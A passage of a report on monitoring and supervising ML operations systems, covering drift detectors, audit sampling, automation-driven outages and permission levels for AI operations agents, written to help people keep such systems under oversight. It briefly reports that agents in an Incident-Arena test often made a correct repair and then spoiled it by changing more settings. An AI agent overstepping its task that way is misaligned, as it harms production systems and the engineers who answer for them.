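Their data cover about nine months of 2023. They trained each model on the first eight weeks, used the next two to choose its settings and tested its two-week forecasts on the rest. The detector, called FEDD (Feature Extraction Drift Detection), looks only at the usage data and never at the forecast errors. It works as follows:

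1. It takes eight weeks of data as a reference and summarises them in eight numbers. These include the variance, how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, how lopsided the distribution is and how often the curve changes direction.
2. It calculates the same eight numbers for the latest two weeks, and repeats this as each new hour of data arrives.
3. It measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are with the cosine distance. For the reference numbers $a$ and the latest numbers $b$, this is $1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, which is zero if both sets have the same proportions.
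4. It keeps a moving average of these distances that gives recent ones more weight, and signals drift if the average rises unusually far.
5. After an alarm, it moves the reference window forward and stops checking until it has enough new data.

The moving average in the fourth step prevents one odd hour from causing an alarm. The new average is $Z_t = (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1} + \lambda d_t$, where $d_t$ is the latest distance. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a usual distance of 0.01, a single distance of 0.05 raises the average only to 0.018. If the distance stays at 0.05, the average reaches about 0.03 after three hours and keeps rising.

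None of the eight numbers measures the average level of use. If a machine's use rose slowly by 20 percentage points but kept the same daily pattern, the detector might register little change, even though capacity planners care most about the level.

At the end of each week, the researchers retrained a model if FEDD had signalled drift that week. They waited until the end of the week because a data scientist has to check the new model and may not be at work when the alarm comes. The table compares this approach with monthly retraining. A positive change means the forecast error, measured by MASE, was higher with FEDD.

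| Machine | Processor: change in error | Processor: fewer retrainings | Memory: change in error | Memory: fewer retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.7% | 67% | −1.5% | 50% |
| 2 | +2.1% | 67% | +1.0% | 50% |
| 3 | +5.7% | 50% | +19.2% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 50% | −5.4% | 50% |
| 5 | +2.2% | 57% | +3.7% | 57% |
| 6 | −1.1% | 50% | +3.0% | 50% |
| 7 | +1.1% | 67% | −4.4% | 67% |
| 8 | −2.2% | 50% | −3.5% | 50% |

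Across the 16 series, the error rose by an average of only 0.8%, and it fell slightly when machine 3's memory series was excluded. The number of retrainings fell by 50–67%. The test lasted between six and seven months, so there were probably two or three retrainings instead of six or seven. That is a useful saving for a bank with thousands of machines, but it is a small number of decisions on which to judge a detector.

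Machine 3 had short, sudden changes that came close together. FEDD detected the first, but the model then retrained on data that contained too little of the new pattern. The data probably changed again while the detector was still paused after that alarm. The detector raised no alarm for about 1,000 hourly readings, or six weeks, despite large changes. With a shorter pause, it might have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed schedule for machines like this one and using the detector for the rest. ING would first have to find out which machines behave this way, and a steady machine can become erratic.

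Missing data caused another difficulty because FEDD, unlike ING's forecasting model, needs an unbroken series. The researchers didn't want to invent values, so they deleted the missing hours and joined the data on either side. This can distort the pattern. If 12 hours are missing, the next daily peak appears to come half a day early, and FEDD could flag this as drift. They saw no such false alarm in their tests, but recommend monitoring the number of missing values alongside the detector. Gaps are easy to recognise, unlike false readings of zero usage.

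ING's case for monitoring the data instead of the errors is weaker for capacity forecasting than for triage. Actual use is known within two weeks of each forecast, at no cost, so a program could compare the two. The researchers ruled out detectors that track errors because of ING's internal rules on extracting model outputs. A company without such rules could track both data and errors, and would notice a forecast that was consistently too low even if the pattern of use hadn't changed.

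FEDD also did worse than scheduled retraining in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024), which used it to decide when to retrain a neural network that detects abnormal measurements. On Yahoo's traffic data, the network's F1 was 0.37 without retraining, 0.41 with FEDD and 0.46 with weekly retraining. On data from Amazon's servers, it was 0.31 without retraining, 0.36 with FEDD and 0.37 with daily retraining.

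### Detectors that need few labels or none

A detector that needs no labels would be most valuable in triage, where an engineer has to spend time on each label. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) argue that detectors that need labels, like DDM, are impractical for this reason, and recommend monitoring changes in the data as a sign of the model's quality. A standard way to detect such changes is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of disks in the training data and 45% of disks this week were cooler than 30°C, the gap at that temperature is 15 percentage points.

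The KS test raises many false alarms, because most changes in the data don't affect the model. McUDI is designed to prevent this by testing only the inputs that matter most to the model's predictions. Its evaluation used data on Google's jobs and a year of data on Backblaze's disks, and defined real drift as a significant change in the model's error rate.

| | Drifts detected | Stable periods recognised | Average of the two |
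|---|---|---|---|
| KS test, disks | 72% | 9% | 0.41 |
| McUDI, disks | 69% | 44% | 0.57 |
| KS test, jobs | 90% | 0% | 0.45 |
| McUDI, jobs | 82% | 1% | 0.42 |

A program that raised an alarm in every period would detect all drifts and recognise no stable periods, and so average 0.5 across the two. McUDI scored slightly above 0.5 on the disks and below it on the jobs. The size of the datasets may explain many of the false alarms. With 100,000 cases in each group, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points is significant in the KS test, and real data nearly always change by that much.

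In practice, McUDI called for retraining in almost every period, about 23 of 25 for the disks and 12 or 13 of 14 for the jobs. Its accuracy was therefore close to that of periodic retraining. Both had an AUC of 0.91 on the disks, and on the jobs McUDI had 0.86 and periodic retraining 0.87. McUDI reduced the number of labels needed for retraining by about 6% on the disks and 9% on the jobs.

Choosing a different detector doesn't reliably solve the problem. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, compared three versions of the KS test on data from Google, Alibaba and Backblaze. The version that used all inputs was the best choice for Google's data but detected no drift in Alibaba's, where the model clearly needed retraining. The other two versions raised so many alarms on Google's data that they used more energy than daily retraining. The best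 detector for each dataset reduced energy use by roughly 40% for Alibaba and less than 10% for the others, but the researchers needed the labels to identify which detector was best.

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Time to Retrain?* that better statistics on the inputs can't fully solve this, because sometimes the inputs stay the same and only their meaning changes. In the earlier example, an error message was harmless until an update made it a sign of lost data. The message could appear as often as before, with the same wording, so a detector that monitors only the inputs would miss the change.

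Their own detector, CDSeer, asks experts for a few labels. It was developed with the telecoms company Ericsson and works as follows:

1. It groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar ones.
2. An expert labels one case from each cluster, and may swap it for an easier case from the same cluster.
3. The program spreads these labels to similar cases and uses them to train a second model, the inspector.
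4. It compares the inspector's answers with those of the model in use, and raises an alarm if they start to disagree more often.

The researchers tested CDSeer on a month of Ericsson router data, which a model used to predict network congestion in the next hour. Equipment upgrades had twice changed what the measurements meant. The researchers compared CDSeer with the Page–Hinkley test, which tracks errors and needs every label, and with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when its own model's predictions are uncertain.

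| Detector | Cases labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% |

CDSeer needed labels for only about 280 of nearly 47,000 cases, in 80 batches, compared with more than 22,000 separate requests from ECHO. However, 100% recall here means finding only two drifts. On Google's job data, CDSeer's precision was 17.6% and its recall 35.7%. Nobody knows when those data drifted, so the researchers used the Page–Hinkley test's alarms as the reference, and some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

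The test closest to incident reports used film reviews. Partway through, the researchers reversed the labels so that positive reviews counted as negative, and CDSeer detected the change with precision and recall of 80%. A complete reversal is much easier to detect than the transfer of one component to another team. But these results suggest that even a few labels can reveal changes that monitoring the inputs alone would miss.

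### Checking a random sample

A random audit directly measures how often the model in use is wrong. CDSeer's labels show only whether two models disagree. Experts may also choose the easiest case in each cluster, while the model may be wrong mainly on the hard ones. Pham and colleagues consider random labelling inefficient because engineers may label many similar cases, but it gives every case the same chance of being checked, including those that look completely normal.

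Suppose a routing model usually misroutes 3% of incidents. Each week, engineers draw 200 at random, determine the right team for each and raise an alarm if the model got 11 or more wrong. If the errors are independent and the true misrouting rate is $p$, the probability of an alarm is

$$P(X \ge 11) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

The table gives this probability, along with those for slightly lower and higher thresholds.

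| Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week (3% misrouted) | Chance of an alarm if misrouting doubles to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 4.0% | 65.9% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 54.2% |

With a threshold of 11, the audit detects the doubling in about two of every three weeks and gives about two false alarms a year. The chance of missing it three weeks in a row is about 4%. DDM would use the same threshold for 200 cases if the lowest earlier error rate was 3%, so a company can run a standard drift detector on labels from an audit instead of labelling every case.

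If each check took as long as Adobe's engineers take to diagnose an alert, 200 checks a week would take about 61 hours. Most should be quicker, because the incident is already over and somebody has usually found the cause. A company that can't spare that much time could spread the 200 checks over a month, but it would then notice the problem later.

Far fewer checks are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. If half of the answers are wrong, checking 20 and raising an alarm at four or more errors will detect the drop 99.9% of the time. At the usual 3% misrouting rate, the same rule gives a false alarm 0.3% of the time. An audit this small would almost certainly have caught the Scout's worst weeks.

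Small problems are harder to find, especially if they affect only one service. Suppose payment incidents are 2% of the total and the model starts to misroute half of them. The overall misrouting rate rises only from 3% to 3.9%, and the audit of 200 incidents raises an alarm in about one week in six. Checking 20 payment incidents separately each week would reveal the problem almost at once. But doing this for 50 services would take 1,000 checks a week, so a company should reserve separate samples for the services where mistakes do the most harm.

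Rare errors are the hardest to monitor. If an agent may wrongly close at most 0.3% of alerts, a weekly audit of 200 closures will usually find one error or none. If the alarm is set at three errors, the audit would detect a doubling to 0.6% in only 12% of weeks. A company that needs such a low error rate has to check thousands of closures or limit the agent to alerts where a mistake does less harm.

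The sample must include alerts that the agent closed and incidents that nobody complained about, because these would otherwise go unlabelled. It should also count each outage once. If one fault sets off 40 alerts and the agent closes them all, several may end up in the sample and cause an alarm over a single mistake.

Auditing a capacity forecast requires a different method, because rereading the records can't reveal demand that the service never met. Engineers can pick a random sample of services that often reach their limits and temporarily give them more capacity. If a service with 100 machines starts using 130, its old limit was hiding demand. When there is no spare capacity, engineers can count the requests that the service rejected or delayed, but this count misses customers who gave up and went elsewhere.

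## What happens when automation acts on wrong or unprecedented data

An automatic system can act on a capacity forecast within minutes, so an audit may come too late. Google's Autopilot supports the case for automation, since it reduced both waste and failures compared with manual limits. Critics worry that the same program could, on rare occasions, act on misleading inputs and resize a service that everything else depends on.

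The outages below involved automated rules, not necessarily learned models, but a learned forecast can fail in the same way because it estimates future need from the same readings. Suppose a model's forecast is the 90th percentile of recent use, with each reading's weight halving every two days. If a fault makes every new reading zero, the older, correct readings make up less than 10% of the total weight after about a week, and the forecast falls to zero.

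Comparing the forecast with recorded use would not reveal the mistake, because the records would also show zero. The forecast would eventually pass a test like Seagull's, which requires three weeks of accurate predictions.

### Google's false zero

Google's User ID Service keeps an identifier for every account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. In October 2020, Google registered the service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and these wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. The error went uncorrected for at least six weeks. According to Google's incident report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, a grace period delayed enforcement. When it expired, automated systems cut the service's quota.

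According to Google, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), the account database has several copies, and the one that coordinates updates, the leader, could no longer write after the cut. The data soon became outdated. For security reasons, the service rejects requests when this happens, so Google could not confirm who its users were.

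Account lookups failed worldwide for 47 minutes, from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific time on 14 December, according to Google's statement in The Interface's *here is what caused the google outage last week* (2020). The outage affected services including Gmail, YouTube and Calendar.

Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case where a single service reported zero load. Google does not explain the gap further. One plausible reason is that the checks compared the proposed quota with reported use. If a service reports using 80 units, such a check would block a quota of 10. If the service wrongly reports using none, the check would allow a quota of 10, because a check that relies on the same false reading as the decision can't catch the error.

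The grace period gave Google weeks to find the mistake, but apparently nobody asked why one of its busiest services looked idle.

### Slack's conflicting signals

Automation can also go wrong when every reading is correct. Slack, a workplace messaging service, describes how this happened on 4 January 2021, the first Monday after the holidays. Traffic went from its lowest level of the year to one of its highest overnight. Network hubs that AWS managed for Slack did not expand fast enough and began to drop data. Slack's web servers then waited longer for replies from the systems behind them.

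Slack used processor use and the share of worker threads in use to decide how many web servers to run. A thread handles one request at a time and stays occupied while it waits for a reply. The example below shows how the two measurements can conflict. It assumes a server with 10 processor cores and 100 threads that receives 1,000 requests a second, each needing 5 milliseconds of processor time.

| | Healthy network | Slow network |
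|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a request | 50 ms | 200 ms |
| Requests completed per second | 1,000 | 500 |
| Threads in use | 50% | 100% |
| Processor use | 50% | 25% |

A rule that aims for 50% processor use would remove half the servers, although none has a free thread.

At Slack, processor use fell first, and autoscaling removed some servers. Slack's dashboards had also failed, so several engineers had logged in to individual servers to investigate. They lost their sessions when those servers were removed, and they turned off automatic removal.

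Thread use soon triggered the opposite response, and autoscaling tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. The program that prepares new servers had to use the same failing network, and it ran into limits on open files and AWS resources. Many new servers never became usable, but they still counted towards the group's maximum size and left no room for working ones. Slack was unavailable from about 7:00 until about 9:15, when it had enough servers to run, though slowly.

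The removal was brief and much smaller than the later, failed expansion, so it probably prolonged the outage less. It most clearly harmed the investigation.

A forecast might have prevented the removal of servers on a Monday morning, but a model that relied mainly on the previous two weeks would have predicted another day of low holiday traffic. Slack's remedy for the network hubs was a calendar reminder to ask AWS for more capacity at the end of the next holiday season.

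### Google's blank fields

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with missing values. The company's first statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), attributed the outage to "an invalid automated quota update". The full report, reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes the update as a policy change and does not specify whether a person or a program made it.

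Two weeks before its outage on 12 June, Google added a quota check to Service Control, the program that decides whether to accept requests to its cloud services. The check could not handle blank fields. Google released it one region at a time, but the faulty code never ran because no policy used the check yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

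Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the check within 40. In some large regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. One of these regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

The outage is relevant because quota systems can spread a bad value quickly, although no automatic system reduced capacity in this case. Google had released the code gradually but had released the data all at once.

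### Demand with no precedent

A forecast based on accurate records can still be wrong if demand starts to follow a new pattern. In March 2020, lockdowns abruptly moved much office work and teaching online, and a model trained on earlier years had no comparable event in its training data.

In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), GitHub, which hosts software projects, reports a more recent surge. Monthly commits (saved sets of changes to code) grew from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, or about 20% a month. A planner who had expected 5% a month would have forecast 1.7 billion for August, and the actual figure was 70% higher.

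Planning for a higher percentile gives little protection against a change this large, because percentiles describe the variation in past data and the change is outside it. In the earlier example of a company that needs 1,000 machines on average, if demand doubled to 2,000, planning for the 99th percentile instead of the 90th would only reduce the shortage from 872 machines to 767.

GitHub's surge was more gradual than a jump within days, so a model retrained monthly could have followed much of it. Hardware was harder to adjust. GitHub installed as much as its data centres' power supply allowed and moved other work to Microsoft's Azure.

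On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak and GitHub suffered an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. A helper program called a sidecar, which carries a service's network traffic, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. According to GitHub's statement in ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*, the autoscaling policy measured load on the main service but not on the sidecar, so it did not add capacity. Requests backed up and overloaded the load balancers. Programs that kept retrying failed requests raised traffic to one login service from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. As with the cache failures at Anthropic, a forecast trained on those request counts would treat the retries as real demand.

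GitHub (2026) plans to include the sidecar in its scaling policies, much as LinkedIn bases its headroom estimates on the scarcest resource. This is hard because engineers often don't know which resource will run out first. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* observes that operators keep systems far from their limits, so they learn little about how the systems behave near those limits. A model's training data will usually contain little about that behavior too.

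### Five safeguards and their costs

Returning to manual control would bring back its failures, as Google's experience before Autopilot shows. The alternative is to restrict what automation may do when its inputs could be wrong. The table applies five such restrictions to the Google and Slack outages. Its verdicts are inferences from the companies' accounts, since nobody has rerun the outages with these restrictions in place.

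| Safeguard | Google, 2020 | Slack, 2021 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing or zero readings as unknown | Would have prevented it | No help, as the readings were correct | Would probably have prevented it |
| Set a floor | Only if the floor did not depend on the false readings | Would have limited the removal | No help |
| Limit the rate of reduction | Only if someone used the extra time | Would have limited the removal | No help, but a limit on how fast data spread would have |
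| Require two independent signals | Would have prevented it | Would probably have prevented the removal | No help |
| Make removal harder than addition | Might have prevented it | Would have limited the removal, but not the harm from adding servers | No help |

**Treating missing or zero readings as unknown.** A zero can mean that a service is idle or that its measurement has failed. If automation can't tell the difference, it should keep the last reliable value and alert an engineer. Microsoft adopted part of this approach after an outage of its GPT-5.2 service on 9–10 March 2026. During the recovery, incomplete capacity data led the routing system to send too much traffic to a few regions while others had spare capacity. According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), the company now stores a known good copy of the routing details.

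The drawback is that idle services keep their machines until someone confirms they are idle. Old values can also be dangerous. A saved copy may still list a region that has since failed, so automation should record the age of each value and stop relying on it after a set time.

A floor is the minimum capacity that automation must leave in place. A common choice would be some fraction of the highest use in the past month. That would not have helped Google in 2020, because the usage readings had been wrong for more than a month, so the floor would have been zero. Google would have needed a floor based on older data or on a separate measurement, such as the database's actual size.

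Floors can be expensive for services whose load varies a lot. If a service needs 100 machines for half the day and 20 for the other half, a floor of 60 machines increases its machine-hours by a third.

A safety check that keeps a minimum amount of capacity in service must assess the combined effect of a change. On 23 July 2026, Microsoft began repairing one optical device in its West US network. A software defect expanded the repair to every optical device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to keep at least one of two redundant paths open, but it examined each device separately and approved the whole operation. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, '26* (2026) estimates that the disruption lasted about five hours.

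**Limiting the rate of reduction.** Suppose a database uses 80 units of its 100-unit storage quota, but monitoring wrongly reports that it uses zero. If automation can cut the quota by at most 10% a day, the quota falls to 90, then 81, then about 73, so the database can't write on the third day. The limit delays the failure by two days, which helps only if someone notices the problem. An alert that compares the quota with reported use won't fire, so it needs another measurement, such as the free space measured by the database itself.

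Limiting how fast automation can reduce capacity delays savings. If a service's needs fall from 100 machines to 50, a limit of 10% a day delays the full reduction by a week and wastes about 122 machine-days. After its 2025 outage, Google similarly plans to spread new data across regions gradually enough to detect errors, so regions will sometimes have different quotas for a while.

**Requiring two independent signals.** Slack's system already used two signals, but it could remove servers based on low processor use alone. A safer rule adds servers when either signal is high and removes them only when both are low. This rule would probably have prevented the removal, because threads were spending more time waiting while processor use fell.

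The signals must not share a source of error. Suppose each of two signals is falsely low 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are falsely low 0.01% of the time. If a shared cause produces half of each signal's errors, both are falsely low about 0.5% of the time, so the second signal only halves the risk.

A backup can fail for the same reason as the main system, as happened during a power failure at one of Google's UK data centres on 20 October 2026. Engineers had disconnected one of two power feeds for repairs when a cable fault cut off the other. The main and standby generator controllers ran the same logic and shared sensors. These sensors were on the supply side of the open switch, so both controllers detected voltage on the disconnected feed and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out, and Google Cloud (2026) reports 6 hours and 8 minutes of disruption. The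 corrected controllers check the position of the switch as well as the voltage.

A second signal costs money to collect, and it can block justified reductions when it is the one that is wrong.

**Making removal harder than addition.** Autopilot does this when it delays removing tasks, because a shortage usually does more harm than idle machines.

*How one quadratic webhook handler pinned our autoscaler at its ceiling*, from Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, describes a service that usually ran about 32 copies. The autoscaler expanded it to its maximum of 256 and kept it there for hours, although outside traffic had only doubled. The underlying cause was three bugs that could turn one incoming message into millions of internal calls, but the scaling rules made the expansion worse. Any of five measurements could trigger an increase, and one of them tracked the busiest copies, which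 stayed busy however many others the autoscaler added.

The rules also allowed adding four copies every 90 seconds but removing only two every 150 seconds, after a five-minute wait. At those rates, growing from 32 copies to 256 takes 84 minutes, and shrinking back takes nearly five hours if no new rush interrupts it.

Adding capacity can also fail to help, as it did at Slack. On 29 September 2026, a surge of traffic exhausted the network connections of a Microsoft service that supports its AI products in Sweden. An automatic health check restarted any server that couldn't connect to the database, so fewer and fewer servers were left to handle the load. Engineers tried adding servers and memory without success. Another entry in Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* describes how service recovered within 18 minutes once the engineers removed the database connection from the health check.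 A server can't handle requests while it restarts, so automation should also limit how many servers it restarts at once, although some faulty servers will then stay in use for longer.

### When safeguards fail together

Several of these outages also disabled the tools needed to end them. In the West US case, Microsoft's automatic rollback system detected the failure and tried to reverse the change, but it needed the network connection that the change had cut. Slack's dashboards depended on the overloaded network hubs. Google's status page went down in June 2025, which delayed the company's first public report by about an hour. Recovery tools therefore need their own network path, storage and login system. This duplication probably costs more than any of the five restrictions on automation.

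Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, objects to treating reliability as a matter of finding and fixing defective parts. Hochstein builds on David Woods's work to argue that every large system is full of hidden defects and still works most of the time, so outages come from interactions between parts. At GitHub, the scaling policy mattered because a new traffic peak, retries and load-balancer limits coincided. A safeguard designed for one outage may do nothing in the next, or may contribute to it, as Microsoft's health check did.

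Hochstein also argues that load testing is the only real way to check an autoscaling policy. A company could extend those tests to bad data, using a copy of its systems. For example, it could report zero usage for one service over a simulated month, leave a quota field blank, or slow the network until processor usage halves. It could then check whether the automation keeps enough capacity and whether an engineer receives an alert before users notice a problem.

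## Which decisions may run without approval, and under what supervision

Testing automation with bad data can show whether an autoscaler handles a false zero correctly, but not whether it should be allowed to remove machines without approval. Supporters of automation, advice and joint testing disagree about this, though the answer can differ between decisions. One product may group alerts, route incidents and restart servers, and a company can set a different level of approval for each task.

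### Five levels of permission

1. **Observe.** The model records its answers and nobody acts on them, as in shadow mode.
2. **Recommend.** An engineer sees the answer and carries out any action by hand.
3. **Act after approval.** The model prepares an action, and software carries it out once an engineer approves.
4. **Act and report.** The software acts at once and notifies a person who can undo the action.
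5. **Act alone.** The software acts and writes a log entry, which nobody has to read.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes attaching conditions to each increase in an agent's freedom, including the tools it may use, the evidence it must collect first, independent checks, a limit on its actions, a way to undo them and an audit record. The survey found 13 operational systems built on language models and tested on real or simulated work. Eight could only read data, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. None had been tested through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. The published evidence is therefore weakest for the agents with the most freedom, though companies may have run such tests privately.

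Approval is worth its cost if

$$p \times c \times H > D$$

where $p$ is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong ones that the approver catches, $H$ is the average harm from a wrong action, and $D$ is the cost of asking, including any harm from the delay. $H$ is larger when an action is hard to reverse or its error takes long to show.

Suppose 1% of proposals to remove machines are wrong, each wrong removal costs €50,000, and the approver catches 60% of them. Approval prevents an average of €300 of harm per proposal and may cost €40 of an engineer's time. Now suppose 10% of proposals to add machines are wrong, but a wrong addition wastes only €200. Approval then prevents €12 of harm per proposal, and a ten-minute wait could prolong an outage. (The formula ignores correct proposals that the approver rejects, which make approval less worthwhile.)

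### Seven decisions

The table shows where supporters of each view would probably place seven common decisions. These placements are inferences from their arguments, and supporters of joint testing would want to test the engineers and the model together before accepting any placement.

| Decision | Automation | Advice | Joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group duplicate alerts | Act alone | Act and report | Act and report |
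| Route an incident | Act alone | Recommend | Recommend |
| Lower a severity | Act and report | Recommend | Observe until tested |
| Close an alert | Act and report | Act after approval | Recommend |
| Add machines | Act alone | Act and report | Act and report |
| Remove machines | Act and report | Act after approval | Act and report |
| Change production settings | Act and report for familiar faults | Act after approval | Recommend |

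**Grouping duplicates** is the easiest case. An engineer can split a wrong group in seconds, and during a large outage nobody has time to approve hundreds of merges. But engineers can miss an unrelated fault if its alert is added to the group. Say a network failure sets off 40 alerts just as a full disk sets off another. If the model groups all 41 and an engineer closes the group when the network recovers, nobody looks at the disk. The model can group alerts without approval if the system keeps the original alerts and reopens any that are still firing after the group is closed.

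**Routing** errors are usually noticed quickly, because the wrong team objects, and are easy to fix by transferring the incident. Waiting for approval may take longer than correcting a mistake, especially at night. A model can therefore reasonably route incidents without approval, and report what it did, for services where it has beaten the engineers' first assignments in a shadow test. People who want the model only to advise would still prefer a list of suggestions, since engineers often know things the model doesn't. Their argument is strongest when the model has low confidence, and a person should route those incidents. A person should also route any incident that a team returns, because otherwise two models could keep passing it back and forth.

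A model could raise an incident's **severity** by itself but lower it only after approval. An engineer woken by a wrongly raised severity soon discovers the mistake, whereas an incident with a wrongly lowered severity may sit in a queue for days before anyone notices. Lowering a severity a few minutes sooner also has little benefit. A company with thousands of alerts a day might be unable to approve every reduction. It could let the model lower the severity of alert types with a long record of correct ratings, and restore the old severity if the number of failures grows.

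**Closing an alert** can be reversed, but only if somebody notices the mistake. If a company accepts at most 0.3% wrong closures, it would need about 1,000 audited closures without an error before it stops requiring approval, counted separately for each type of alert. It can reduce the risk by having the system reopen an alert if the measurement is still abnormal half an hour later. That catches a lasting fault but not a brief one that destroyed data.

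**Adding machines** is quick to reverse, and a shortage does harm within minutes, so autoscaling can run without approval up to a spending limit. It needs the limit because adding servers sometimes makes no difference, as Sentry found. Supporters of joint testing would also want a report of each large increase, because extra capacity can hide a fault such as a memory leak. A company can't easily return hardware it has bought, though, and a day's review adds almost nothing to a delivery time of months, so supporters of all three views can accept requiring approval for purchases.

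**Removing machines** is harder to undo than adding them. The company can't recover requests that fail before it restores capacity, and someone else may have taken the spare machines. The error may not show until the next peak. Since delay only leaves some capacity idle, those who want software only to advise have a good argument for requiring approval. But a large company can't review every change, as Google's manual limits showed. A practical compromise is for a person to approve the rule, including its floor and rate limit, and for the software to act within it and report what it does. Larger reductions and anything that deletes data should wait for approval.

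**Production settings** vary too much for a single level of supervision. Turning off a new feature with a switch that engineers have tested is easy to reverse. A new quota policy can crash a critical program worldwide within seconds, as one did at Google in 2025, so an engineer should approve it and the company should introduce it one region at a time. For rehearsed actions, an agent could act and report, but only once per incident, because agents in Incident-Arena often made the correct repair and then spoiled it by changing more settings. Salter quotes Long as favouring read-only access during incidents, which would rule out even rehearsed actions.

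### What current products allow by default

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's operations agent, has two main modes, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*. In Review mode, the agent asks before it changes Azure infrastructure. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and then reports. New agents start in Review, but incident response plans start in Autonomous, and the agent's general setting applies only to plans with no mode of their own. An administrator who sees "Review" in the general settings could therefore wrongly assume that the agent will ask before it acts on an incident. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

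Permissions also limit what an agent can do without approval. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, a company chooses between Reader and Privileged access. Even in Autonomous mode, a Reader agent can restart a server only by using an administrator's permissions for that one operation. A Privileged agent with a default response plan can restart it without approval.

The name "Reader" is slightly misleading, because every agent also receives a role that lets it acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings. Closing alerts is one of the riskier triage decisions, and a changed monitoring setting could stop later alerts from firing. Microsoft says approval buttons appear only for infrastructure operations, and its examples do not include closing an alert. A company that wants approval for closures should set an explicit rule for the tool that closes alerts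 and test it.

AWS chose stricter defaults for DevOps Agent, which could only read data until 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) describes the new controls in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The agent cannot make changes until a company creates a role for it and then turns on a separate setting, which is off by default. An operator must approve every change, and the agent's temporary credentials cover only the approved operation. The agent will not delete resources even if the role permits deletion and an operator approves it.

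The role's policy, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, permits nearly every action outside identity and account management. The temporary credentials and a list of supported actions that AWS maintains set narrower limits. Takayama observed both limits in two staged failures. In one, the agent found that a database had lost a firewall rule but could not restore it because that action was not on the list. In the other, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, and the application recovered after Takayama approved the change.

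These controls make the agent safer but less useful, since an engineer had to repair the database connection by hand. They were in place for DevOps Agent in August. AWS has since released Ops Agent, which MarketBeat calls the next evolution of DevOps Agent, so customers should check whether the controls still apply.

Both products enforce some limits outside the language model, which is safer than relying on written instructions that the model may misread or ignore.

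### When approval becomes a formality

Microsoft advises customers to watch an agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automate the kinds they always approve. This is sensible if the engineers checked each proposal, but the approval record would look the same if they had clicked "Approve" every time without reading.

A month also provides few cases. The Adobe alert that fired 72 times in twelve weeks would produce about 24 proposals in four weeks. Even if all 24 were right, the agent's true error rate could be as high as about 12%. That rate may be acceptable for restarting a test server, but not for closing alerts about payments.

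Approval loses its value as the approver's attention falls. In the earlier example of removing machines, approval prevented €300 of harm per proposal because the engineer caught 60% of the mistakes. If the engineer caught only 5%, approval would prevent €25 of harm and cost more than it saved. The company might also accept riskier proposals because it would believe it had a safeguard.

The prompt can make this more likely. Microsoft's example prompt attributes an application's slowness to high memory use, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer who gets this at 3 a.m. has little to check it against. A better prompt would show when memory use began to rise, what else changed at that time, how to undo the action and what will probably happen if nobody acts. It should also link to the query behind each claim. Explanations did not protect the participants in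 the nursing experiment, so even a better prompt needs testing.

The company can measure $c$ by replaying old incidents and mixing in wrong proposals that can't affect production. If engineers reject 12 of 20 wrong proposals, they catch about 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The company should also count how many correct proposals engineers reject, because an engineer could catch every mistake by refusing everything. If the catch rate is low, asking for approval less often may help, since engineers can spend more time on the decisions that matter.

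### An owner, a fallback, a switch and practice

Whatever level a company chooses, somebody has to notice when it stops being suitable. The arrangement below would work for both triage and capacity models.

One named person, with a deputy, is responsible for each model and can lower its permissions without asking anyone. This owner keeps a list of the decisions the model may make, the permission level for each, the evidence for that level and the error rate at which it will be lowered. The owner also receives the results of random audits. The owner should work for a team that suffers from the model's mistakes. For a capacity model, the owner should be responsible for both outages and the hardware bill. Otherwise, the model may drift towards whichever error causes its owner less trouble.

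When the company adopts a new version of the underlying language model, risky decisions should require approval again until that version has passed the same tests. Otherwise the company would be relying on the record of a model it no longer uses.

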